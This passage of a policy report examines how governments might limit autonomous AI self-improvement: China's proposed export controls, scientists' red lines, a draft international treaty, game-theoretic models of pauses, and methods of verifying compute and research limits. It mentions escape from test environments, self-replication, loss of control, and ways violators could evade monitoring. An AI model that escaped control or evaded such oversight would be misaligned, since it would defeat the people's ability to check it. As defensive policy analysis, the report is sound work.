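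Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the condition on computer systems would cover models already public. Anthropic found, for example, that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had led the American government to restrict Fable.

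### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need an export licence.

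The public could comment on the proposed changes until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal, so the licence requirement does not yet appear to be in force.

The most important entry for open-weight models covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any of three tests.

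According to Epoch AI estimates used by ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. By the usual formula, a model that uses 104 billion weights for each token (fragment of text), as Kimi K3 does, would need to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than four times as many as Qwen3 did.

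**At least 2 trillion weights.** Four Chinese models passed this test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. This test suits Chinese models better than the first, because designs like Kimi K3's keep the operation count low, but a developer could keep its model just below the limit. No model from DeepSeek or Zhipu had reached 2 trillion weights, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to do so.

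A note defines **"global leading" ability** as a place in the world's top ten in public rankings. The model's rank at the time of export would count, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ranking can cover overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the draft does not name a ranking body. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could therefore need a licence because of its popularity. It led the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to the analyst Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A developer might avoid the licence by waiting until newer models pushed its own out of the top ten, provided the model met neither of the other tests.

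A company's obligations depend on how the model goes abroad. The Commerce Ministry explained the differences in a question-and-answer text, which 凤凰网 published in full as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
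| The developer gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |
| Foreigners use it through an app or programming interface | No licence |
| Somebody passes on weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry says automatic approval will basically let companies export as soon as they report. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. For imported goods, such a licence usually takes ten working days. A similar wait for technology would be about as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, but it would delay only a model's publication, and the developer could use the model to build the next one in the meantime.

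Automatic approval would not apply to the prohibited technologies, which include AI that can generate malicious code and evade defences well enough to attack critical systems. Colville reports that the criteria for this entry mention escaping from a test environment and self-replication. Self-replication is not self-improvement, but the entry shows that the ministries have considered at least one kind of loss of control.

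One duty has applied since 16 October. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register the export first, even if it was already under way. The duty covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it or its weights for use abroad, and cases where a foreigner takes control of the technology's owner. ChinaTalk connects the last of these with Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review.

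Registration is a report, not an application for permission. Early use suggests it can be quick. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, software that makes models cheaper to run. If the account meant this release, registration took at most four days.

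### Withheld weights and weaker cyber skills

By mid-November, Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban on offensive cyber technology, but the evidence is stronger for some changes than for others.

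Alibaba had commercial reasons to withhold its weights. It runs a large cloud business and can charge customers who have no other way to use its best model. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January, in which engineers wanted to publish the weights in full and managers prioritized revenue. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba had also offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, while DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing theirs.

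Alibaba then returned to open release with Qwen 3.8, asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. Its second reversal came after Announcement 48, so official pressure may have caused it. But People's Daily Online reported on 27 November that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open-source model in the world. A general ban on releasing very large models would have stopped Moonshot too. The remaining explanations are a commercial decision or a private instruction to Alibaba alone, and the commercial one needs fewer assumptions.

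The weaker cyber skills seem more likely to have an official cause. Two companies made similar changes soon after the ministries proposed to prohibit exports of this ability. Prohibited technology gets no automatic licence, so weakening a model is an obvious way to remain free to publish it. Still, the companies may have acted partly on their own judgment. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities would soon make real harm possible. Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft but after the ministry's meetings with companies.

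*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster's July issue of the Transpacifica newsletter, named two signs of government intervention to watch for. The first was that developers that used to publish their best models would release only closed ones. Alibaba is a poor example because it had already alternated between open and closed releases. The second was evidence that open models contained limits the government had required. Open models now contain limits, but no published order shows that the government required them.

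### What this would do for self-improvement

Announcement 48 governs transfers abroad. A company in Shanghai could run an autonomous training loop on its own cluster, using each model to build the next, without an export licence, as long as nothing left China. Even if Beijing stopped all releases, a Chinese developer catching up with slower American companies could continue. The draft therefore addresses only the part of the gap that depends on publication, and its automatic licences would leave most of that part open.

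The draft would do little to restrict the team. The weights it has downloaded are public and therefore exempt. If its two Chinese members post-trained Kimi K3 on a cluster in China, the successor would still exceed the size limit, and they would need a licence to send its unpublished weights to their American colleagues. But the ministry lists joint research that uses foreign resources among the cases for automatic approval. If the team trained the successor in the fourth country, the new weights might not count as a Chinese export at all, because the ministry asks whether restricted technology moves out of China.

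Other entries on the list could matter more than the one on weights. The draft would require licences for advanced agent technology, including task planning, tool use and cooperation between agents. This technology and the training methods in the core-technology entry make up much of what an autonomous training loop needs besides a model. If Beijing approved open releases automatically but strictly controlled private transfers of this technology, foreigners would still get capable models, but not the software that Chinese developers use to improve them.

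The recent cuts to models' cyber skills would probably do little to prevent self-improvement. A model trained without material on attacking networks can still write a training script or judge the result of an experiment. Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk. Removing the material is still harder to undo than a trained refusal, because someone who wanted the missing skill would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

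The draft may even have brought some releases forward. ChinaTalk notes that exempting public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, though the company may have planned that timing anyway.

### What Beijing might want

Colville thinks the priority is to monitor releases rather than obstruct them. Officials would learn who exports what, and companies could publish much as they do now. The quick registrations and the release of K3.1 Pro support this reading. ChinaTalk also expects the interim registrations to give Beijing better data for its final decision. But Colville warns that the system would let officials delay or block a release whenever they chose. China's controls on rare earths disrupted foreign industry largely because the ministry was slow to issue ordinary licences.

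The controls may instead be meant mainly to protect know-how. ChinaTalk says the frontier-model entry mainly protects intellectual property, and describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that other countries depend on. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of "preventing the outflow of core technologies". If this is the main aim, automatic approval for open releases seems odd, because anyone can study the design of a published model. It makes more sense if Beijing cares most about the code, data and companies behind the weights.

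The ministry justifies the controls mainly on safety grounds, saying that restricting technologies such as AI-driven malicious code will keep dangerous tools from hostile groups and ensure that AI remains under human control. The cyber prohibition fits this explanation, but the test based on a model's popularity does not, because a widely used model is not necessarily dangerous.

The first refusals would help to distinguish these aims. If Beijing cared most about safety, it should block models with strong cyber or biological skills even when their designs were ordinary. If it cared most about protecting know-how, it would be stricter about training code and foreign takeovers, and would allow the release of most weights. Delays that followed new American chip restrictions, regardless of what the models could do, would suggest Beijing was using the licences as leverage. Long periods of automatic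 approval would favour Colville's reading.

China's domestic rules would be better evidence of its concern about self-improvement than its export decisions. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said in November that the country intends to build security measures into AI development, and the commission is speeding up new safety standards. If those standards required a person to approve each new round of training, they would be evidence that regulators are concerned about the training loops themselves. Ding and Anderson do not mention such a requirement.

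Beijing may also be waiting for American developers to encounter the dangers first. Chinese experts have told Webster that extraordinary risks such as loss of control would probably appear first in American models, which could give officials time to block the next Chinese release. This approach would fail if an American company kept an incident secret. It could also fail if a model became more dangerous after its release, which is plausible because better software made the already published GLM-4.7 much more effective at training other models.

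## International limits on autonomous self-improvement

Neither China's export controls nor the proposed American laws could stop all five members of the three-country team. An agreement between governments might stop them all. If the United States, Canada and China accepted a common limit and each enforced it against its own residents, even for work done on foreign chips, every member could face charges at home.

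International arrangements differ in how far they bind governments. A declaration records what its signers believe or intend and creates no legal duty. A dialogue commits governments only to meet. A treaty binds the states that join it, but they usually have to pass their own laws before its limits apply to companies and researchers. A club of willing states binds only its members, but they can withhold chips or market access from outsiders. A red line is a limit that nobody should ever cross. Any of these arrangements can include one, so its force depends on who has adopted it and in what form.

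### The scientists' red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a statement that made self-improvement a red line. It said that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covered creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit any government.

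This wording is stricter than the sample ban in that a person would have to assist as well as approve, and a click might not count as assistance. It is looser in that it arguably permits what Claude agents did in the *Athanor* experiment, because the small assistant they trained was far less able than Claude. The phrase "be able to" also makes the limit depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone lets it. That is hard to apply to published models, whose abilities can grow as other people write better software for them.

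In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The call urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice of limits to them. The organisers' examples included a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the earlier requirement for human assistance and leaves governments to decide which improvements are significant. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on a list of red lines.

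A third appeal, in late 2025, focused more on the result of self-improvement than on the process. Tens of thousands of people asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Companies have promised less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model would break that promise only if Zhipu's own threshold ruled it out. A developer may also cross a limit by accident. At the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen spoke, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it, according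 to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. The dialogue may already be behind schedule. The Free Press Journal reports that the officials due to take it further, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently did not meet about it in November. The status of both arrangements is unclear.

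Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he ranked this among the trip's major achievements. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and jacquesthibs describes China's record of the meeting as short and not much more detailed. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the leaders did make a written commitment on nuclear war in Shenzhen, where they and Vladimir Putin signed up to a joint declaration that it "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision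 to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's account went further than Bessent's. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that, besides "joint guardrails", both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". None of these accounts mentions a limit on self-improvement. Bessent's point concerns how armed forces use a model, so both countries could honour it fully while their companies ran autonomous training loops.

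Chinese officials have at least read about the danger in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which they take seriously. Four days before Trump's remarks, the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

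China uses the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to widen access to AI. In July, the month it began, Xi called for AI to become a driving force for shared prosperity in all countries, according to Li (2026), in *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms*. The organisation could host talks on limits on self-improvement, but there is no sign that membership now restricts how a country trains its models.

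### A draft treaty

Researchers have proposed much stricter terms than governments have discussed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would aim to stop AI progress before AI can automate AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades.

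The draft would prohibit any new training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

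These limits would not stop the smallest training loops. *Athanor* used at most about 5 × 10^21 operations, half the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could do that much computing in about nine days without approval or inspection. They would need almost five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Much of the work on self-improvement would presumably fall under this ban, since better algorithms and software can improve AI without larger training runs. The ban is the part of the agreement that would cover a university group with a single chip. It would also be the hardest part to define and, in the United States, to defend in court, because it could restrict what scientists publish as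 well as what they run.

People who already held published weights could keep them, because no treaty can recall every copy. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling, but the ceiling applies to new training and the draft is meant to preserve access to existing applications. The chip limit would affect these people more. A server with eight B300 chips can run Kimi K3, but it provides more computing power than 16 H100s, so the three-country team would have to use it in a monitored facility.

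Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful technology and America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that later advances could weaken it. Agents have since become much better at post-training small models, which makes the plan's limits on chips and training runs less adequate on their own.

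### How a limit would end

A government may hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot tell when the limit will be lifted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None listed conditions that would end the whole agreement once met. Most set out what happens if a member wants to leave before the goal is achieved.

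A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers expecting the limit to lapse could use the time to prepare for a burst of new development. A council of experts could instead decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its decisions and resent its power over them. An agreement could also have no end date. International law would still let a member withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

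Finke recommends combining these. The limit would last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members could respond before an outsider that had just acquired the chips caught up. The notice period gives less protection against a member that withdraws, because it would already have its data centres and could resume training the day it left.

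### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the time that countries would have to respond if one of them secretly broke a pause. The model begins with a leader that stops alone while a follower carries on. The follower advances at a speed of *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the progress it makes through its own research, *G* is its distance behind the leader, and *δ* is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower has less to learn as it comes closer, so it slows down. If *G* is the distance when the leader halts, it draws level after

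*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and gets 80 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it slows to a fifth of its earlier speed by the end. If it got only half its progress from the leader, as ChinaTalk's rough estimate suggests, it would need little more than eight months. Gan infers a share of 81 per cent from the lag and catch-up time proposed by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of Chinese laboratories.

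The model also includes a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, which makes the leader's researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. When the follower races, this rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent, but raises the global chance from 80 to 87 per cent. The rule delays the leader most in the final months, when AI models are most dangerous, so the follower gets closer to the leader while its own models are highly capable. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If both countries finish their programmes instead, the rule lowers the global risk from 99 to 97 per cent.

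If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

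In the main example, each government values cooperation at 2.5, an unanswered secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Neither government gains by cheating if the other has at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting it in time, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) is about 0.32. As the available time shrinks, keeping that chance constant requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, when the follower would need less than 6.9 months to catch up, the burden of monitoring exceeds what either government gains from the agreement. The table shows how other assumptions change that date.

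| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind | It never starts |

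From month 31.8, a cheat could not catch up before the pause ends and work restarts as planned at month 36, so the calculation no longer applies. The figure does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose the governments' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and assumed that every report of cheating is true and public. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may last only 12.4 months. The result is even more sensitive to the level of danger. With the catastrophe risks from the model's scenario, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know this.

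In this model, reducing what a follower learns from the leader delays the follower more than limiting its growth in computing power does. Halving the rate of learning adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Safeguards against distillation might therefore help an agreement last.

### States that stay out

An agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, would not bind any others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

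They expect that once Washington and Beijing joined, most other countries would follow in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. States that refused would face sanctions, visa bans and controls on chips and chipmaking supplies. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project, though threatening to do so could itself cause a conflict. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a gentler precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and nearly every country joined. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could offer outsiders a similar choice between joining and losing access, though this approach would have the same weaknesses as American export controls.

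If the fourth country, where the team rents its chips, refused to join the agreement, the five researchers would still be subject to the laws of the three countries where they live. But five residents of the fourth country could legally do the same work with the same downloaded model. The agreement would make such groups rarer, and they could no longer recruit openly in the countries with the most AI researchers.

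The larger difficulty is persuading the United States and China to join. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, and told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. This rules out a world regulator more clearly than a deal with Xi, since Trump has also said that the two of them would work on "reasonable regulations". Bessent, who insists that America "must stay ahead", argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but a limit on self-improvement would be directly about competition.

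Chinese critics object to slowing down at all. The Global Times article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocks the idea that Beijing would panic and clamp down on its own companies. Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes a more immediate fear in Beijing, that people will use AI to tear society apart. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. A treaty between governments would address his complaint about vested interests, but not his preference for market forces.

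Chinese companies also have a financial stake in AI self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the researchers expect automated AI research to become a competitive advantage. In September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and its self-training system.

A pause would also freeze China in second place, which Salib thinks Beijing would never accept permanently. Gan's model gives this some support. By default, both countries in the model expect equal control over the outcome of a race. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8. A deal might therefore have to offer China something besides safety, such as chips. But chips would make China faster if it later cheated.

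Even the Chinese opponents of a slowdown think smaller steps are possible. Gong wants the two governments to make the incident channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. Their negotiators would then have to decide whether a government must report a model that starts training its successor without permission.

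## Whether a limit on self-improvement can be verified

A duty to report unauthorised successor training would be of little use if other governments could not check the reports. Verification means gathering enough evidence to be confident that someone else is following a rule, and its difficulty depends on the rule. An inspector might have to establish that nobody carried out a large training run, that nobody did certain kinds of research, or that a person approved each step of a permitted run.

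| What the inspector checks | Chips and power | Code and records | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large training run took place | Thousands of chips running for weeks, with the electricity and cooling they need | Chip sales, building permits, training logs | Builders, suppliers, engineers |
| Nobody did forbidden research | Often a few chips for a few days | Experiment code, notes, drafts, papers | The researchers and those close to them, unless an AI agent did the work |
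| A person approved each step | No trace | Approval logs, the agent's instructions, the start time of each run | The person who approved and any colleagues who watched |

Large training runs are the easiest to check because few sites can host them. Research is harder to check because a useful idea can begin with a small experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them even under a cap of eight H100 chips. To show that nobody was doing such work, inspectors would have to check every small cluster in the world and read the code to know whether an experiment broke the rule.

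Inspectors couldn't detect human approval from a chip's power use, so they would depend on witnesses and on approval logs, which might be incomplete. Many employees at a large company would know how approvals really worked, but only five people would know in the three-country team.

### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of limits on computing power into three tasks: monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Very few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If inspectors could not tell what a known site was doing, its operator could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they were off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first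 as limits get stricter.

Satellite images work well for finding sites with roughly 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling plants. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

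Even so, the figure is far too high for the strictest proposals. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days. Other proposals set the ceiling as high as 10^27, which the same site would take about eight years to reach. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one.

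Sales records can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on how many somebody could be hiding, and most of those chips may belong to small companies.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

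*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence about large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against people determined to keep a secret. The technical sources could provide stronger evidence, and some chips already have relevant security features, but many of the other devices do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification could leak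 trade secrets and concentrate power among those who run it.

Simple physical monitoring is the verification method closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. The precedent is START, the series of treaties under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites START as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspection despite deep distrust, though he doubts that today's leaders would agree to such inspection for AI.

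Researchers have also built and tested software that distinguishes training from other work. The version in Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, uses nine ordinary readings, such as a chip's temperature, power draw and memory use, without access to the user's code or data. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time in about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases, which involved unfamiliar and disguised work.

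To enforce a limit by monitoring chips, a regulator would need hardware whose readings the chip's owner could not falsify, and developers have yet to put such hardware in place. Even perfect hardware would only reveal that a chip was training a model, not whether the training method was forbidden.

### Twenty-eight ways to check research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. It assumes an agreement like the draft treaty Scher co-wrote, but leaves open which research to ban. It sorts the mechanisms into four groups and ranks those in each group informally, weighing effectiveness against privacy, difficulty and the technical work still needed. It rarely judges political feasibility directly, partly because that depends on who would run the inspections.

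#### Secret projects

Whistleblower programmes rank first among the eight mechanisms aimed at secret projects. Governments would set up anonymous reporting channels and offer rewards, perhaps with asylum for an informant's family. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers such programmes easy to introduce, minimally intrusive and hard to abuse.

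Intelligence gathering accounts for the next two of the eight. Scher also considers it straightforward for agencies to watch known organisations for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. Unknown projects are harder to search for than secret weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint, and research needs few of them. However, people who break the rules for ideological reasons may publish their results. The three-country team plans to publish its weights, so it would be easy to find this way, but only after the loop had run.

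Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the researcher's own government supervising to prevent misconduct. Scher thinks governments could also introduce interviews without much preparation. International search warrants are more intrusive. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches of homes, offices and computers. The convention already allows short-notice inspections that a state may not refuse, but no state has ever asked for one.

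The last three are weaker or more specialised:

- **Leadership emphasis.** Presidents and other leaders would publicly tell subordinates that secret AI research is a serious offence even under orders. This would discourage violations more than detect them.
- **Lie detectors.** Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation.
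- **Sting operations.** Investigators would pose as organisers of an illegal project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent to it. Police use the method against drug dealers and terrorists. Scher ranks it last in the group and does not estimate its cost.

A sting operation could plausibly catch a chip owner who rents to anyone without asking questions, but it would be less useful against a small group of friends who recruit no one else.

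#### Known laboratories

The second group applies to organisations that openly do related work, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. They would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. The table follows Scher's order of priority.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | An AI model screens code and experiment logs and reports only suspected violations | One of the most useful methods and can protect privacy, but inspectors must know that it sees everything and that nobody can fool it |
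| Resident auditors | Inspectors work at the laboratory full time, as at American nuclear plants since 1978 | Better evidence than written records, but probably less acceptable |
| Monitoring software | Programs record what researchers do on work devices | Common in companies, but oversight by outsiders would be new |
| Checks on chip-design tools | Software suppliers watch for forbidden designs | Relevant only if the agreement restricts chip research |
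| Checks on chip factories | Manufacturers and inspectors examine new chips | Possible because so few factories make advanced chips |
| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions declare that no forbidden work is under way | Cheap and easy, but ineffective against a competent cheat |
| Registration of plans | Laboratories submit research plans in advance | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
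| Review before publication | Inspectors screen results before release | Would change the open habits of computer science |
| Education | Researchers learn the rules and how to report violations | Fairly cheap, but supports other checks and verifies nothing itself |
| Records on request | Laboratories keep notes, code changes and computing logs for inspection | Easier and more acceptable than resident auditors, with weaker evidence |
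| Tests of models | Outsiders look for unexplained gains in ability | Useful when governments will accept little else, but only a reason to investigate further |
| Controlled workplaces | Researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices | For use if monitoring alone is not enough |

Several of these measures could also help to verify human approval, although Scher does not discuss that rule. A resident auditor could ask an engineer to explain a plan approved that morning. Records provided on request could include every approval, and signed statements would make it risky for managers to tell staff to approve plans without reading them. An automated review could flag code that lets an agent start a round by itself.

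#### Chips and the spread of knowledge

The third group covers chips that inspectors already monitor. Scher especially favours checking the code of training runs for unfamiliar methods, because a secret project that had discovered one would probably want to use it on a large, known cluster. Inspectors could also scan what AI models write for forbidden research. Companies already run such scans for other kinds of misuse, but it would be difficult to prove to outsiders that the scans cover everything.

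Checking a model's training data for forbidden improvements needs more research. So does recognising experiments from how chips behave, since forbidden research may look like permitted research. The group's last mechanism would allow chips to run only approved models, much as copy protection restricts films, but Scher notes that copy protection has a poor record.

The fourth group of measures is meant to prevent violations. Governments could stop developers from building models that can automate AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. They could prevent such models from spreading, or require laboratories to keep their methods and data secret. The first two measures come too late for skills that open-weight models already have, such as post-training small models.

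Scher considers whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, automated reviews and the search for unfamiliar training methods the most useful mechanisms, and secret data centres the hardest problem. Governments could abuse many of the other mechanisms to suppress dissent or legitimate research. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

### How long a violation has to last

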